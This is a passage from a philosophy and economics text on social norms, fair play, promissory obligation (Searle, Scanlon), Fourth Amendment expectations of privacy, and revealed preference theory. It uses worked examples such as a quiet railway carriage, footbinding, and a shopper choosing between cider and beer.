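Bicchieri and Chavez found in 2010 that people also take advantage of unclear norms. They used an ultimatum game, in which the responder can refuse an offer and leave both players with nothing. Proposers could split 10 dollars equally, keep 8 and offer 2, or let a coin decide between the two. Bicchieri and colleagues report that 44 per cent chose the equal split, 44 per cent chose the coin and 12 per cent kept 8 dollars outright. All the responders considered the equal split fair, but only 52 per cent considered the coin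 fair, which favours the proposer on average, whereas proposers had guessed 79 per cent on average. Many proposers acted as Hume's sensible knave would when responders couldn't tell whether a coin had decided. Bicchieri and Sontuoso note that keeping 8 dollars became the most common choice in that version.

### Footbinding

For centuries, families in much of China bound their young daughters' feet so tightly that the bones broke, and many girls walked with difficulty for the rest of their lives. In Tinghsien, a rural district south of Beijing, the proportion of girls with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919. Gerry Mackie, who cites these figures in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), explains why the custom was so stable and why it ended so fast by treating it as a convention. Parents believed that a girl with natural feet would not find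 a good husband, and this was true as long as other families believed it. Reformers therefore persuaded families to pledge, as a group, that they would not bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet.

The driving game with unequal payoffs gives a rough model of this. If each family gets 3 when all leave their daughters' feet natural and 1 when all bind them, each does best to bind whenever the chance that the others will bind is above three quarters. So a mother who wanted her daughter to marry had an instrumental reason to bind the girl's feet, and also a good one to join a pledge. But the girl is not a player. Her pain counts only as far as her parents cared about it, so the calculation can't show what they ought to have done to her.

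Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates dispute the marriage explanation of footbinding. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), they argue that binding kept young girls sitting at spinning and other handwork, and that it disappeared as factory goods made this work unprofitable. If they are right, footbinding was closer to a rational response to economic conditions, and pledges did less to end it than Mackie thought.

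Under Hart's theory, on either explanation, there was a rule that mothers ought to bind their daughters' feet, provided that people criticised families who didn't. Dworkin would say that the rule imposed no duty, because he thinks a practice inconsistent with the rest of morality imposes none. That is surely right, but his argument relies on a moral premise that doesn't come from the practice.

Sugden can explain why a bridegroom's parents might have felt cheated by a bride whose feet had not been bound. On Gilbert's theory, the adults of a village might even have owed it to one another to keep up footbinding. Neither theory gives a moral reason to break a child's foot, and a six-year-old girl had made no commitment.

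On Bicchieri's theory, mothers bound their daughters' feet because they thought other mothers did and would think badly of them if they refused. Some of these beliefs may have been false, like those of the veiled women in her earlier example. If so, Bicchieri and colleagues suggest, telling people what their neighbours really think may help to end the practice. If every mother had sincerely approved of footbinding and had been right about what the others did and thought, the norm would have been harder to change but just as bad for the girls.

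### Fairness to people who comply

A better argument for a duty to follow some customs appeals to fairness. Hart had proposed it in 1955, in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* When people limit their freedom by following common rules, he argued, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. John Rawls called this the duty of fair play. In 1964 he added that a person has this duty only if the arrangement is just and they have accepted its benefits.

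Suppose that one of the regular passengers has slept on the train every morning for a year and has been glad of the quiet. Today a talkative friend of his gets on. The argument runs:

1. Other passengers have given up conversation so that everyone can have quiet.
2. He has accepted the benefit of their restraint.
3. One ought to do one's share in a just arrangement whose benefits one has accepted.
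4. So he ought to keep quiet.

The third line is a bridge premise, so the argument doesn't break Hume's law. Unlike the argument from disturbance, it gives some weight to the silence of the 92, but only when they stay quiet for the sake of the others. Passengers who are asleep or have nobody to talk to give up nothing, so he owes them nothing in return.

The principle of fair play also gives a reason to condemn the sensible knave. He profits from other people's honesty whether or not they catch him, so secrecy does not make his fraud any fairer. But this reason won't move him if he doesn't care about fairness.

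Robert Nozick attacked the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns to spend a day entertaining everyone. One man has enjoyed listening from his window. Nozick thought the man had no obligation to give up a day when his turn came, because otherwise people could put others in their debt simply by thrusting benefits on them. A. John Simmons replied in 1979 that the principle covers only benefits that a person accepts willingly and knowingly, not those merely received. This restriction deals with Nozick's case, but it greatly reduces the number of customs that the principle can support, since most people receive the benefits of their society's customs without choosing to.

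The sleeping passenger might claim that he received the quiet without seeking it, like the music through the window. That claim would be hard to defend if he had walked past three noisier carriages every morning to reach this one.

Fairness doesn't support footbinding. The custom was unjust to the girls, and a mother who left her daughter's feet alone was not taking advantage of mothers who bound their daughters' feet. Fairness doesn't yet oblige the newcomer to the carriage to keep silent either, because on her first morning she has accepted nothing from anyone. She ought not to disturb 40 people without a good reason, but that would be true even on a train with no custom of silence.

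## Promises and other expectations people rely on, since 1964

The newcomer to the railway carriage has told the other passengers nothing and accepted nothing from them. If she had promised to keep quiet, most people would say she ought to because she had given her word. Her promise would be a fact, just as the silence of the 92 is, but it seems to bind her in a way that their silence doesn't. In *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), the American philosopher John Searle argued that an obligation follows from the fact that someone has made a promise, without any moral premise.

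### From "I hereby promise" to "ought"

Searle's example is a promise to pay five dollars. Below, the plain numbers mark the steps of his argument and the letters mark the premises that connect them:

- (1) Jones uttered the words "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars".
- (1a) In conditions C, anyone who utters those words promises to pay Smith five dollars.
- (1b) Conditions C hold.
- (2) So Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
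- (2a) To promise is to place oneself under an obligation to do the thing promised.
- (3) So Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
- (3a) Other things are equal.
- (3b) Other things being equal, anyone who has placed himself under an obligation is under it.
- (4) So Jones is under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
- (4a) Other things are equal.
- (4b) Anyone who is under an obligation ought, other things being equal, to fulfil it.
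- (5) So Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars.

Conditions C are whatever must hold for a person to make a promise by saying these words. Smith must be present, both men must be conscious and speak English, and Jones must be speaking seriously, so he can't be acting in a play or under hypnosis. Searle admits that the list has imprecise boundaries, but he thinks every item on it is an ordinary empirical matter. He regards (2a), (3b) and (4b) as tautologies that only state what "promise", "obligation" and "ought" mean.

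The clause about other things being equal appears twice because the argument can fail in two ways. Smith may release Jones from the obligation, or the obligation may remain but give way to a weightier one, such as an earlier debt. Deciding which debt is weightier requires a moral judgement, so the clause looks like a hidden moral premise. Searle answers that the clause holds whenever nobody can in fact give a reason why Jones shouldn't pay. We have to weigh reasons only if somebody gives one, and often nobody does.

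If that answer fails, Searle would move the clause into the conclusion, making it "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars". This is still an "ought", and Searle insists it isn't an instrumental one, since it doesn't depend on whether Jones wants to be trusted again.

### What makes a promise a fact

Searle explains the argument by distinguishing two kinds of fact. Brute facts, such as Jones having made certain sounds, could hold in a world without institutions. Institutional facts, such as Jones having made a promise or a piece of paper being worth five dollars, depend on constitutive rules, which create the activity they govern. The rules of chess are constitutive because checkmate is impossible without them, whereas table manners only regulate eating, which people would do anyway.

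In Searle's later work, these rules have the form "X counts as Y in context C". In *Searle's derivation of promissory obligation*, Tsohatzidis (2020) describes how they build on one another. Certain noises count as an English sentence among English speakers, and uttering that sentence in the right setting counts as making a promise.

One of the constitutive rules of promising is that anyone who makes a promise undertakes an obligation. So in Searle's view, anyone who says that Jones promised to pay has already granted that Jones ought to pay, other things being equal. Searle thinks philosophers miss this because they confuse two questions. The first is whether we ought to have an institution of promising at all, which has no trivial answer. The second is whether, given that institution, one ought to keep one's promises, which he thinks is like asking whether triangles have three sides.

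### Where a moral premise comes in

Searle's critics thought he had slipped in a moral premise, but they disagreed about where. Flew (1964), in *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, located it in the step from (1) to (2). One of his comparisons is with the word "infidel", which in some circles both describes a person's beliefs and condemns him for them. An outsider can agree about what a man believes and still refuse to call him an infidel. Similarly, a detached observer can report that Jones did what people who accept the institution *call* promising. The facts support this report, but nothing follows from it about what Jones ought to do. Someone who says without reservation that Jones promised has also accepted the institution, which a person can decline to do while agreeing on the facts about the utterance.

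Searle had anticipated something like this. He imagined an anthropologist who follows the whole argument but concludes only that, according to the locals, Jones ought to pay. Searle replied that a parallel argument in reported speech may well fail to reach an "ought", but that this is irrelevant to the original. Flew agreed, and said that the original still needs the commitment that the anthropologist leaves out. Sikora (1975) argued similarly, accepting that a promise entails at least a prima facie obligation but denying that facts alone can establish that somebody has promised.

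Hare (1964), in *The Promising Game*, compared premises (1a) and (2a), taken together, with the rules of baseball. A player who meets certain conditions is out, and a player who is out must leave the field, so a player who meets the conditions must leave the field. It is a tautology that *in baseball* he must leave, because baseball is by definition the game with those rules. But this combined rule isn't itself a tautology, because it governs how players act and not just how they talk about the game. Likewise, (1a) and (2a) together mean that anyone who utters the words in conditions C undertakes an obligation, and Hare thought this was a moral principle.

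Searle could make either premise true by definition, but he would need a different definition each time. If "promising" means saying certain words in certain conditions, (1a) is trivial, but (2a) is the substantial claim that people who say those words acquire obligations. If "promising" means undertaking an obligation, (2a) is trivial and (1a) is the substantial claim.

Hare also imagined a society whose members have obligations, such as feeding their children, but can't yet acquire one just by saying so. Someone suggests the phrase "I hereby undertake an obligation". The others don't see how saying this could oblige anyone. To convince them, the inventor has to get them to accept the principle that people ought to do what they undertake in these words. Once they accept it, they have to do things they didn't have to do before, so they have adopted more than a new way of talking.

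Promising would die out if nobody accepted the principle that people have a duty to keep their promises, but it can survive if a few people don't. Hare's example is a Machiavellian politician who makes promises while thinking that nobody has a duty to keep them. He deceives people but doesn't contradict himself.

Thomson and Thomson attacked the later steps in a reply published the same year, *How not to derive 'ought' from 'is'*. As Pigden summarizes their objection, "other things are equal" means that nothing makes it false that Jones ought to pay, which is itself a moral claim. Pigden thinks this defeats the derivation as Searle wrote it, but not the version that puts the "other things are equal" clause in the conclusion, because "unless something defeats the obligation, Jones ought to pay" is still a moral statement.

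Pigden himself objects to the link between the promise and the "ought". If the link were true by definition, nobody who understood the word "promise" could deny it. But William Godwin did deny it in 1793. He argued that what I promise to do is nearly always already right or wrong, so whether I ought to do it doesn't depend on my promise. This may be bad moral philosophy, but Godwin understood what the word "promise" meant.

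Pigden illustrates the point with a duel. In 1829 Lord Winchilsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, of plotting to bring in popery, and Wellington challenged him. Searle's argument can be applied line by line. Wellington uttered certain words, so he issued a challenge, so he placed Winchilsea under an obligation to fight or apologise, so Winchilsea ought to have fought or apologised. All this is correct by the code of honour, but many people at the time who understood the code as well as anyone thought duelling barbaric.

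### Searle's defence, and how much he proved

Searle replied to this kind of objection in 1969 by claiming that nobody can be under an obligation without having in some sense accepted it. On that view, a challenge can't oblige a man who never accepted the code, so the parallel with promising fails. Pigden answers that many people have thought themselves bound by duties they never accepted. Orestes, for example, had a duty to avenge his father and a duty not to kill his mother, and consented to neither. Searle's reply also wouldn't help with two gentlemen who had both sworn to live by the code of honour, because even though they consented, we can still ask whether either ought to shoot at the other.

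Pigden concludes that Searle has derived only a practice-relative "ought", meaning that the rules of promising require Jones to pay. To conclude that Jones *morally* ought to pay, we need the further premise that people morally ought to follow those rules.

Searle comes close to conceding this in his 1969 revision of the argument, where he dropped the clause about other things being equal and concluded that Jones ought, "as regards that obligation", to pay. *The Varieties of Normativity* calls this a humble sense of "ought", dramatically different from the one that has occupied moral philosophers. Searle's stated target was the general thesis that no evaluation follows from a description. In *Deriving "ought" from "is"* (1969), he gives another example: calling an argument valid evaluates it, although its validity follows from descriptive statements about it. But "valid" here means that the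 argument meets a logician's standard, and someone could accept that it does without agreeing that people ought to argue validly.

Butchard and D'Amico (2018), in *Searle on Normativity and Institutional Metaphysics*, defend Searle's argument as a reply to Moore and say it was not the disaster some critics have claimed. Tsohatzidis, however, finds a problem in Searle's later theory that every institutional fact brings rights or obligations with it. The fact that Jones's noises were an English sentence is institutional, so by Searle's own later standards the argument starts from an evaluative premise at line (1) and doesn't go from "is" to "ought".

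Pigden's verdict is right about what follows from the words and the rules. Langton (2015), in *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act*, shows why this matters by comparing Jones's promise to a master's order to a slave. The order also creates an "ought" that wasn't there before. If an institution were enough to create a moral obligation, the slave would have a moral duty to obey.

The obligation to keep a promise may still be more serious than a rule of chess. Mary Midgley objected to the comparison with games in *The Game Game* (1974), and Flew himself thought that tolerable social life was impossible without promising. That is an excellent reason to follow the rules of promising, but it supports Pigden's missing premise rather than making the premise unnecessary. It also doesn't explain why Smith in particular has a complaint if Jones doesn't pay. We would expect Smith to be indignant on his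 own behalf, not on behalf of the institution.

### Scanlon's principle

One natural explanation of Smith's complaint is that he was counting on the money. Searle had dismissed this idea in a sentence, arguing that a man who merely states his intentions also creates expectations but doesn't commit himself. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed the idea in "Promises and Practices" (1990) and *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998).

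Scanlon denied Hume's claim that promises need a social practice. He imagined two strangers on opposite banks of a river they can't cross, each with the other's weapon at his feet. The first uses signs to lead the second to expect that if he throws back the spear, he will get his boomerang in return. The second throws the spear, but the first walks off without returning the boomerang. The two share no custom of promising, yet the first man seems to have done the same kind of wrong as someone who breaks a promise.

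Scanlon's principle of fidelity, which he calls Principle F, has six conditions. Applied to Jones and Smith, they are:

1. Jones voluntarily and intentionally leads Smith to expect that he will pay, unless Smith consents to his not paying.
2. Jones knows that Smith wants to be assured of this.
3. Jones acts with the aim of giving this assurance, and has good reason to believe that he has given it.
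4. Smith knows that Jones has these beliefs and intentions.
5. Jones intends Smith to know this, and knows that he does.
6. Smith knows that Jones has this knowledge and intention.

When all six hold, Jones must pay, unless Smith consents to his not paying or Jones has some special justification.

The word "voluntarily" excludes promises made at gunpoint. The second condition excludes assurances that nobody wants, such as a bad singer's assurance to his hosts that he will sing. The last three make the transaction open, so that Jones isn't influencing Smith's expectations without Smith's knowledge. Smith can release Jones because the assurance was for Smith's benefit.

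Scanlon also accepts weaker duties. Someone who has intentionally or carelessly led another person to rely on him must take reasonable steps to prevent a serious loss, though a timely warning or compensation may be enough. Principle F requires more, because Smith wanted to be sure of getting the money, not just to be warned in time if he wouldn't.

Scanlon defends the principle with his general test of right and wrong, which is whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle as a basis for general agreement. People have good reason to want assurances they can depend on. The burden on the person who gives one is small, because he can always say "I'll pay if I can" instead.

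Principle F is a bridge premise, which connects a duty to facts about what two people do, want, know and intend. Scanlon doesn't claim that it is true by definition. Someone who rejects his test of right and wrong might also reject the principle, or want a different argument for it.

### Which comes first, the trust or the duty?

Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace argued in "Promises and Practices Revisited" (2003) that an account like Scanlon's goes round in a circle. Suppose that Jones is conscientious but has nothing to gain by paying, and that nobody but Smith will ever hear of the matter. The objection then runs:

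1. By Principle F, Jones has a duty to pay only if he has given Smith an assurance that he will.
2. Smith isn't assured unless he has some reason to think that Jones will pay.
3. The only thing that would move Jones to pay is a duty to do so.
4. So Smith has reason to expect payment only if he has reason to think that Jones has the duty.
5. But Jones doesn't have the duty until Smith expects payment.

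Trust is still consistent on this account, but so is distrust. If Smith trusts Jones, Jones acquires the duty and pays, and if Smith doesn't trust him, Jones has no duty and doesn't pay. Smith turns out to be correct either way, which puts him in the same position as one of Lewis's drivers on a road without rules. The words "I promise" were supposed to give Smith a reason to trust Jones, but on this account they don't.

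One reply is that the third line is rarely true. Most people who make a promise already mean to keep it or care about their reputation, so the hearer has reason to trust them apart from any duty, and the duty adds a further reason. This reply covers most everyday promises, but people tend to want a promise precisely when they doubt the other person's motives.

A second reply starts from the weaker duties. Even before Principle F applies, Jones has a duty not to mislead Smith about his plans. So if Jones is conscientious and says he will pay on Friday, he probably intends to. That gives Smith some reason to expect the money, but it doesn't settle what he wanted to know, which is what Jones will do on Friday. Jones can be honest about his present intention and still change his mind before then, and the weaker duties allow this if he gives enough warning.

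Kolodny and Wallace bring back the social practice. Where people generally keep their promises and everyone gains from it, a person who breaks one takes unfair advantage of the rest. This duty doesn't depend on what Smith expects, so Smith can rely on it when he decides whether to trust Jones. Once Smith trusts Jones, Principle F gives Jones a second duty, this one to Smith. If Jones then fails to pay, he wrongs both Smith and everyone who keeps up the practice. This breaks the circle, but it doesn't help the two men at the river. The one who threw the spear must have had some other reason for confidence, or he was taking a chance.

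Their view also accounts better for promises that nobody believes. Suppose a man who has let his sister down many times promises to drive her to hospital, and she thanks him and books a taxi. He knows she doesn't believe him, so Scanlon's third condition isn't met, but if he stays in bed he has still broken a promise. Principle F applies only when all six conditions hold, so it can be true without covering every promise.

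### Setting clocks by a man's walk

According to a well-known story, people in Königsberg set their clocks by Immanuel Kant's afternoon walk. Suppose a man with similar habits has passed his neighbours' windows at half past three every afternoon for the last thousand days. One neighbour, Anna, has no reliable clock and gives her mother medicine when he goes by. Tomorrow he would rather stay at home with a book. In the first of three cases, he has never spoken to the neighbours about his walk. In the second, he has told them, "You may set your clocks by me if you like." In the third, Anna has explained about the medicine, and he has promised to pass at half past three tomorrow.

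| Scanlon's conditions | He only walks | He says they may use his walk | He promises Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. He intentionally leads her to expect the walk | No | Only in part: he confirms that the walk is regular | Yes |
| 2. He knows that she wants to be assured of it | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| 3. He aims to assure her and has good reason to think he has | No | No: he aims to be helpful about a habit | Yes |
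| 4–6. All this is open between them | No | No: only the permission is open | Yes |

In the first case he may stay at home. Anna's prediction is false, but he hasn't wronged her. If he happened to learn about the medicine, he ought to tell her he wasn't coming, but so should anyone else who knew, because the reason is the danger to her mother.

In the second case he has invited people to use his walk. If he knows that somebody could be harmed by relying on it, he ought to warn them before he changes his habits, but he doesn't have to keep walking. In the third case a warning isn't enough unless Anna releases him. The word "promise" isn't essential, since "You can count on me tomorrow", said in answer to her request, would meet the same conditions. Some remarks will fall between the second case and the third, and it may be unclear what the speaker has committed himself to.

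How confidently people can predict an action is a poor guide to whether anyone has a duty to do it. Anna may be 99 per cent sure that a man who has walked on a thousand afternoons will walk today, and only 90 per cent sure that a forgetful man who has promised to come will do so. Only the forgetful man has a duty. If predictions were enough to create duties, people could put a man under an obligation by watching him from a window, and the more regular his habits were, the less free he would be to change them. He would have good reason to reject such a principle. Anna would lose little without it, because she can ask him for a promise.

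The 88 passengers who expect silence are in the same position as the neighbours in the first case. The newcomer hasn't led them to expect anything, and they haven't asked her for an assurance.

### Expectations of privacy

American judges have had to decide which expectations the police must respect, even though the police have usually given no assurances. In 1965 FBI agents without a warrant attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth in Los Angeles and recorded Charles Katz placing bets. In *Katz v. United States* (1967) the Supreme Court ruled, seven to one, that this violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches.

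In a separate opinion, Justice Harlan set out the test that courts later adopted. The person must actually have expected privacy, and society must be prepared to recognise that expectation as "reasonable". Katz had shut the door of the phone booth, and Harlan thought a caller who does so is entitled to assume that nobody is listening in.

Critics say the *Katz* test is circular, because it makes legal protection depend on people's expectations of privacy, which themselves depend on what the law protects. A government could then abolish the right by announcing that everyone was under surveillance. The legal scholar Anthony Amsterdam remarked in 1974 that half-hourly announcements on television would be enough. Promises raise a similar problem, since the expectation and the duty each seem to depend on the other. But the objection to *Katz* includes a causal claim, that expectations change when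 the law does, and a survey can test that.

In "The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity" (2017), Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz tested whether a Supreme Court ruling changed how much privacy people expected. The Court ruled unanimously in *Riley v. California* (2014) that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. Kugler and Strahilevitz surveyed samples of Americans, weighted to match the census, shortly before the ruling, shortly after it, and again one and two years later. Just after the ruling, people expected somewhat more privacy in their phones, but the change was small and confined to the 40 per cent who said they had heard of the decision. A year later, expectations had returned to their level before *Riley*, and they were still there after two years.

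The ruling was clear, surprising and widely reported, so if court decisions shape public expectations, as the circularity claim holds, this one was likely to do so. It moved opinion only slightly and for less than a year, which suggests that the expectations courts consult are not just products of their own judgements. However, the study covers only one ruling, which extended privacy. It doesn't show how people would react to Amsterdam's broadcasts or to years of using devices that track them.

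Even steady expectations could be the wrong ones for the law to protect. The Supreme Court accepted in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) that if the government had conditioned people to expect no privacy, judges would have to make a "normative inquiry" into what the Fourth Amendment ought to protect. They need one in ordinary cases too, since a "reasonable" expectation has to be more than an accurate forecast. In *Rakas v. Illinois* (1978) the Court gave the example of a burglar in a summer cabin in the off season, who may have excellent grounds to expect that nobody will disturb him but has no legal right to privacy there.

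## Economists' inferences from choices to welfare, since 1938

Kugler and Strahilevitz asked Americans how much privacy they expected. Economists have usually relied more on what people buy than on what they say. Mill had treated people's desires as evidence of what is desirable, and many twentieth-century economists treated people's purchases as evidence of their desires. If both inferences worked, an economist could use purchase records to work out which prices would leave customers better off.

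### Samuelson's programme

The economists of the 1870s explained purchases by utility, which they took to be a feeling of pleasure. *The Road to Rationalization* (Hands) describes how their successors gave up the feeling and kept only a ranking of options as better or worse for the person choosing. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to do without the ranking too. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) explains that Samuelson thought economics had shaky foundations as long as nobody could observe utility. He therefore tried to derive the theory of demand from restrictions on observable choices.

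Economists now call Samuelson's main restriction the weak axiom of revealed preference. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, explain it in terms of prices. A shopper who buys bundle A when bundle B would have cost no more reveals a preference for A over B. The axiom says that she then never reveals a preference for B over A, so she buys B only when A would cost more. In symbols, where p·A is the cost of A at prices p, if she buys A when p·A ≥ p·B, then q·A > q·B at any prices q at which she buys B.

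According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, Samuelson also wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off. If she could still afford what she bought before but chose something else, she is apparently better off. A theory of demand doesn't need this stronger claim, since we can predict what someone will buy without knowing whether it is good for her.

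### Two shopping trips

A shopper buys cider and beer in January and again in February, after the prices have changed. Bundle A is four ciders and three beers, and bundle B is six ciders and one beer.

| | Price of cider | Price of beer | Cost of A | Cost of B | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **January** | 1 | 2 | 10 | 8 | A |
| **February** | 2 | 1 | 11 | 13 | B |

In January a shopper paid 10 for A when she could have bought B for 8. In February she paid 13 for B when she could have bought A for 11. These choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference.

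No set of scores can make every bundle she buys score higher than any cheaper one, because January requires A to score more than B and February requires B to score more than A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the axiom to rule out longer circles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that fitting scores exist for any finite set of purchases that passes a slightly relaxed version of this test. Economists call such a set of scores a utility function.

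By Samuelson's welfare test, the shopper was better off in February, when she bought B although she could have bought A again. But her January purchase suggests that she was worse off in February, because in January she had turned down B for A. Her tastes may have changed, or she may have misread a label. Perhaps she shopped in January and her husband shopped in February. Demuynck and Hjertstrand report that household purchases often fail tests that treat the household as a single person. She may also be trying to give up drinking, in which case neither bundle served her interests. The receipts are consistent with all these explanations, so the problem is one of identification.

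Even when a person's purchases are consistent, a gap remains between what she buys and what is good for her. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, Samuelson said that physicists find it useful to describe a ball as rolling down a slope as if to minimise a certain quantity, although the ball has no wants. A woman who always bought exactly what her husband told her to might satisfy the consistency axiom all her life, but her purchases would reflect his preferences.

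### Duty and commitment

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen attacked the programme in "Behaviour and the Concept of Preference" (1973). One of his examples was the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. If both stay silent out of loyalty, an observer who infers preferences from choices will conclude that each prefers silence to confession. But each may think that confessing would be better for himself.

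In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment with an example quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012). If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, your concern is sympathy, and you gain when the torture stops. If you feel no worse but think torture is wrong and are ready to act against it, your concern is commitment. Sen wrote that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

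Suppose the cider workers were on strike in January, and the shopper bought less cider out of loyalty to them. She would have enjoyed B more, so her January purchase reflects something she values but not what was best for her. A policymaker then has to decide whether to promote her enjoyment or the cause she gave it up for. Even complete knowledge of her motives would not settle that question, because it is one of justification.

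*Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes Sen's complaint that economists use one preference ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, view of what should be done and actual choices. Sen wrote that a man with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". He proposed also ranking the rankings themselves, to describe cases such as a smoker who wishes he wanted cigarettes less.

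Some economists reply that they never claimed to know anyone's motives. On this view, which Beck calls behaviourism about preference, saying that someone prefers A to B means only that she would choose A in certain circumstances where B is available. Hédoin (2016), in *Sen’s criticism of revealed preference theory and its ‘neo-samuelsonian critique’*, accepts that contemporary versions of revealed preference theory partly escape Sen's objections, but thinks the objections still apply outside consumer choice and markets.

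The reply makes it easy to identify what someone prefers but harder to justify the inference that getting it makes her better off. "She is better off when she gets what she prefers" sounds plausible when "prefers" describes her judgement of what matters. If it describes only what she picks, the sentence means that she is better off when she gets what she picks, which is false if she picks a second-hand car that turns out to be bad. Hare made the same objection to Searle, that a definition which makes one step trivial leaves the next one unsupported.

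### What did she think she was buying?

The American philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that we can't infer preferences from choices without knowing the chooser's beliefs. Any choice is consistent with any preference if the chooser's beliefs are strange enough. Beck illustrates Hausman's point with a case from Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that she likes eating spoonfuls of wasabi will be bad at predicting what she eats next.

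The textbook theory avoids the problem by assuming that consumers know everything they need to know about their options. This is a fair approximation for someone buying her usual beer, but a poor one for someone choosing a pension. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), Hausman concluded that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. They can still infer preferences from choices, as long as they also look for evidence about beliefs by asking people or testing what they know.

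In another of Thoma's examples, whether a woman's choices look consistent depends on how an observer describes her options. She drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. She looks inconsistent until we treat "tea before a meeting" and "tea on an ordinary day" as different options. But if we may always draw finer distinctions, "cider in January" and "cider in February" are different goods too, and nobody can violate the axiom. The observer has to decide which differences could reasonably matter to the chooser, and he can't learn this from her choices alone.

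Hausman and Michael McPherson suggested in 2009 that economists should treat preferences only as evidence of welfare. When people are looking after themselves and are good judges of their own interests, what they prefer is probably good for them. This version of the inference is modest and sensible, but it requires someone to check, for each kind of choice, whether people are good judges.

### Which choices should count?

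Sometimes an irrelevant detail changes what people choose. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported in 2001 that an American company had begun to enrol new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Under this rule, 86 per cent of new employees took part, compared with 49 per cent of those hired the year before, who had to sign up. Both groups were free to join or stay out, so it is hard to tell from their choices how many preferred to save.

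Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a way to judge welfare from such choices. They count x as better than y for someone only if she never chooses y when x is available. An employee who would save under one default but not under the other gives no verdict, and neither does the shopper with her cider. The relation can't go round in a circle, provided that she can face all the options at once:

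1. Suppose that x is better than y in this sense, y is better than z, and z is better than x.
2. Offer her all three.
3. She can't choose y, because x is available. She can't choose z, because y is available. She can't choose x, because z is available.
4. But she has to choose one of them, so the circle is impossible.

Bernheim and Rangel would narrow the gaps by leaving out suspect choices. American visitors to London sometimes step in front of a car after looking the wrong way. Because they misread the situation, we don't infer that they wanted to be hit. Similarly, if the shopper mistook the cider for apple juice in February, we could ignore that purchase and conclude that A was better for her.

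Bernheim defends this approach as defining welfare directly by choice, without guessing at the objectives behind it. The identification step then requires much less inference, but the argument relies more on its normative assumption. Bernheim and Rangel need the premise that policy ought to treat what a person consistently chooses, except in suspect choices, as good for her. The lifelong smoker consistently chooses cigarettes. To exclude his choices, we would need a reason to call craving a malfunction, and a description of his brain doesn't give us one without some view about what the brain ought to do.

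### Purified preferences

A more ambitious repair is to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended policies based on this approach in 2003. They imagined a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the display. Since something has to go there, they thought the manager might as well choose the food that would make customers better off, as judged by the customers themselves. The standard for that judgment was roughly what people would choose with full information, unlimited cognitive ability and no lack of willpower.

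In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that this approach treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts his choices. They ask us to imagine someone who reasons flawlessly but has ordinary human feelings. When the cake is at the front of the cafeteria, he feels like cake, and when the fruit is at the front, he feels like fruit. He knows the calories and has made no mistake in logic. Removing every error may therefore not reveal a fixed preference for cake or fruit.

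This objection to the identification step works against purification in cases like the cafeteria, but not in the case of Sam and her wasabi, where we can easily say what she would have chosen if she had known. In *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (2023), Beck tries to save more of the project by dropping the inner agent. He understands purification in terms of structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how she reasons.

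But there is usually more than one way to make attitudes consistent. The shopper would be consistent whether she ranked A above B or B above A, so an economist who picks one ranking is choosing for her. Purification also makes the normative assumption that her corrected preferences have more authority than the ones she acts on. That is plausible when the correction supplies a fact she would thank us for. But an economist who corrects for "lack of willpower" gives more weight to the regret someone feels an hour after ordering cake than to the desire that led them to order it.

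### Opportunity instead of preference

Sugden's alternative, developed in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), is to ask what people are able to get rather than what they really prefer. He thinks each of us has an interest in being able to get whatever we turn out to want, whether or not our wants are consistent. In January the shopper had 10 to spend. With 12 at the same prices, she could have bought everything she could buy before and more. Sugden would call that an improvement without needing to know what she bought.

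This avoids most of the identification problem, but it gives no verdict in many cases, such as hers, because neither month offered her everything the other did. In January she had 10 to spend and could have bought ten ciders, which would have cost 20 in February, when she had only 13. In February she could have bought thirteen beers, which would have cost 26 in January.

The normative assumption is that more opportunity is better for the person who has it. People sometimes reject this in their own case, as when a smoker asks his wife to hide his cigarettes. Sugden answers that people ask for such restrictions less often than behavioural economists suppose, and that those who want them can usually arrange them. This answer is persuasive for cake but weaker for heroin, because we may doubt that someone is better off with a supplier next door, even if he would never agree to move.

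### Asking people what they would pay

Clean coastlines aren't sold, so there are no records of people buying them. To value such things, economists collect stated preferences, which are rankings that people report when asked. The most common method is contingent valuation. According to the OECD's *Contingent valuation method*, researchers use a questionnaire to set up an imaginary market. They describe the good, who would provide it and how people would pay, and then ask respondents what they would pay for it.

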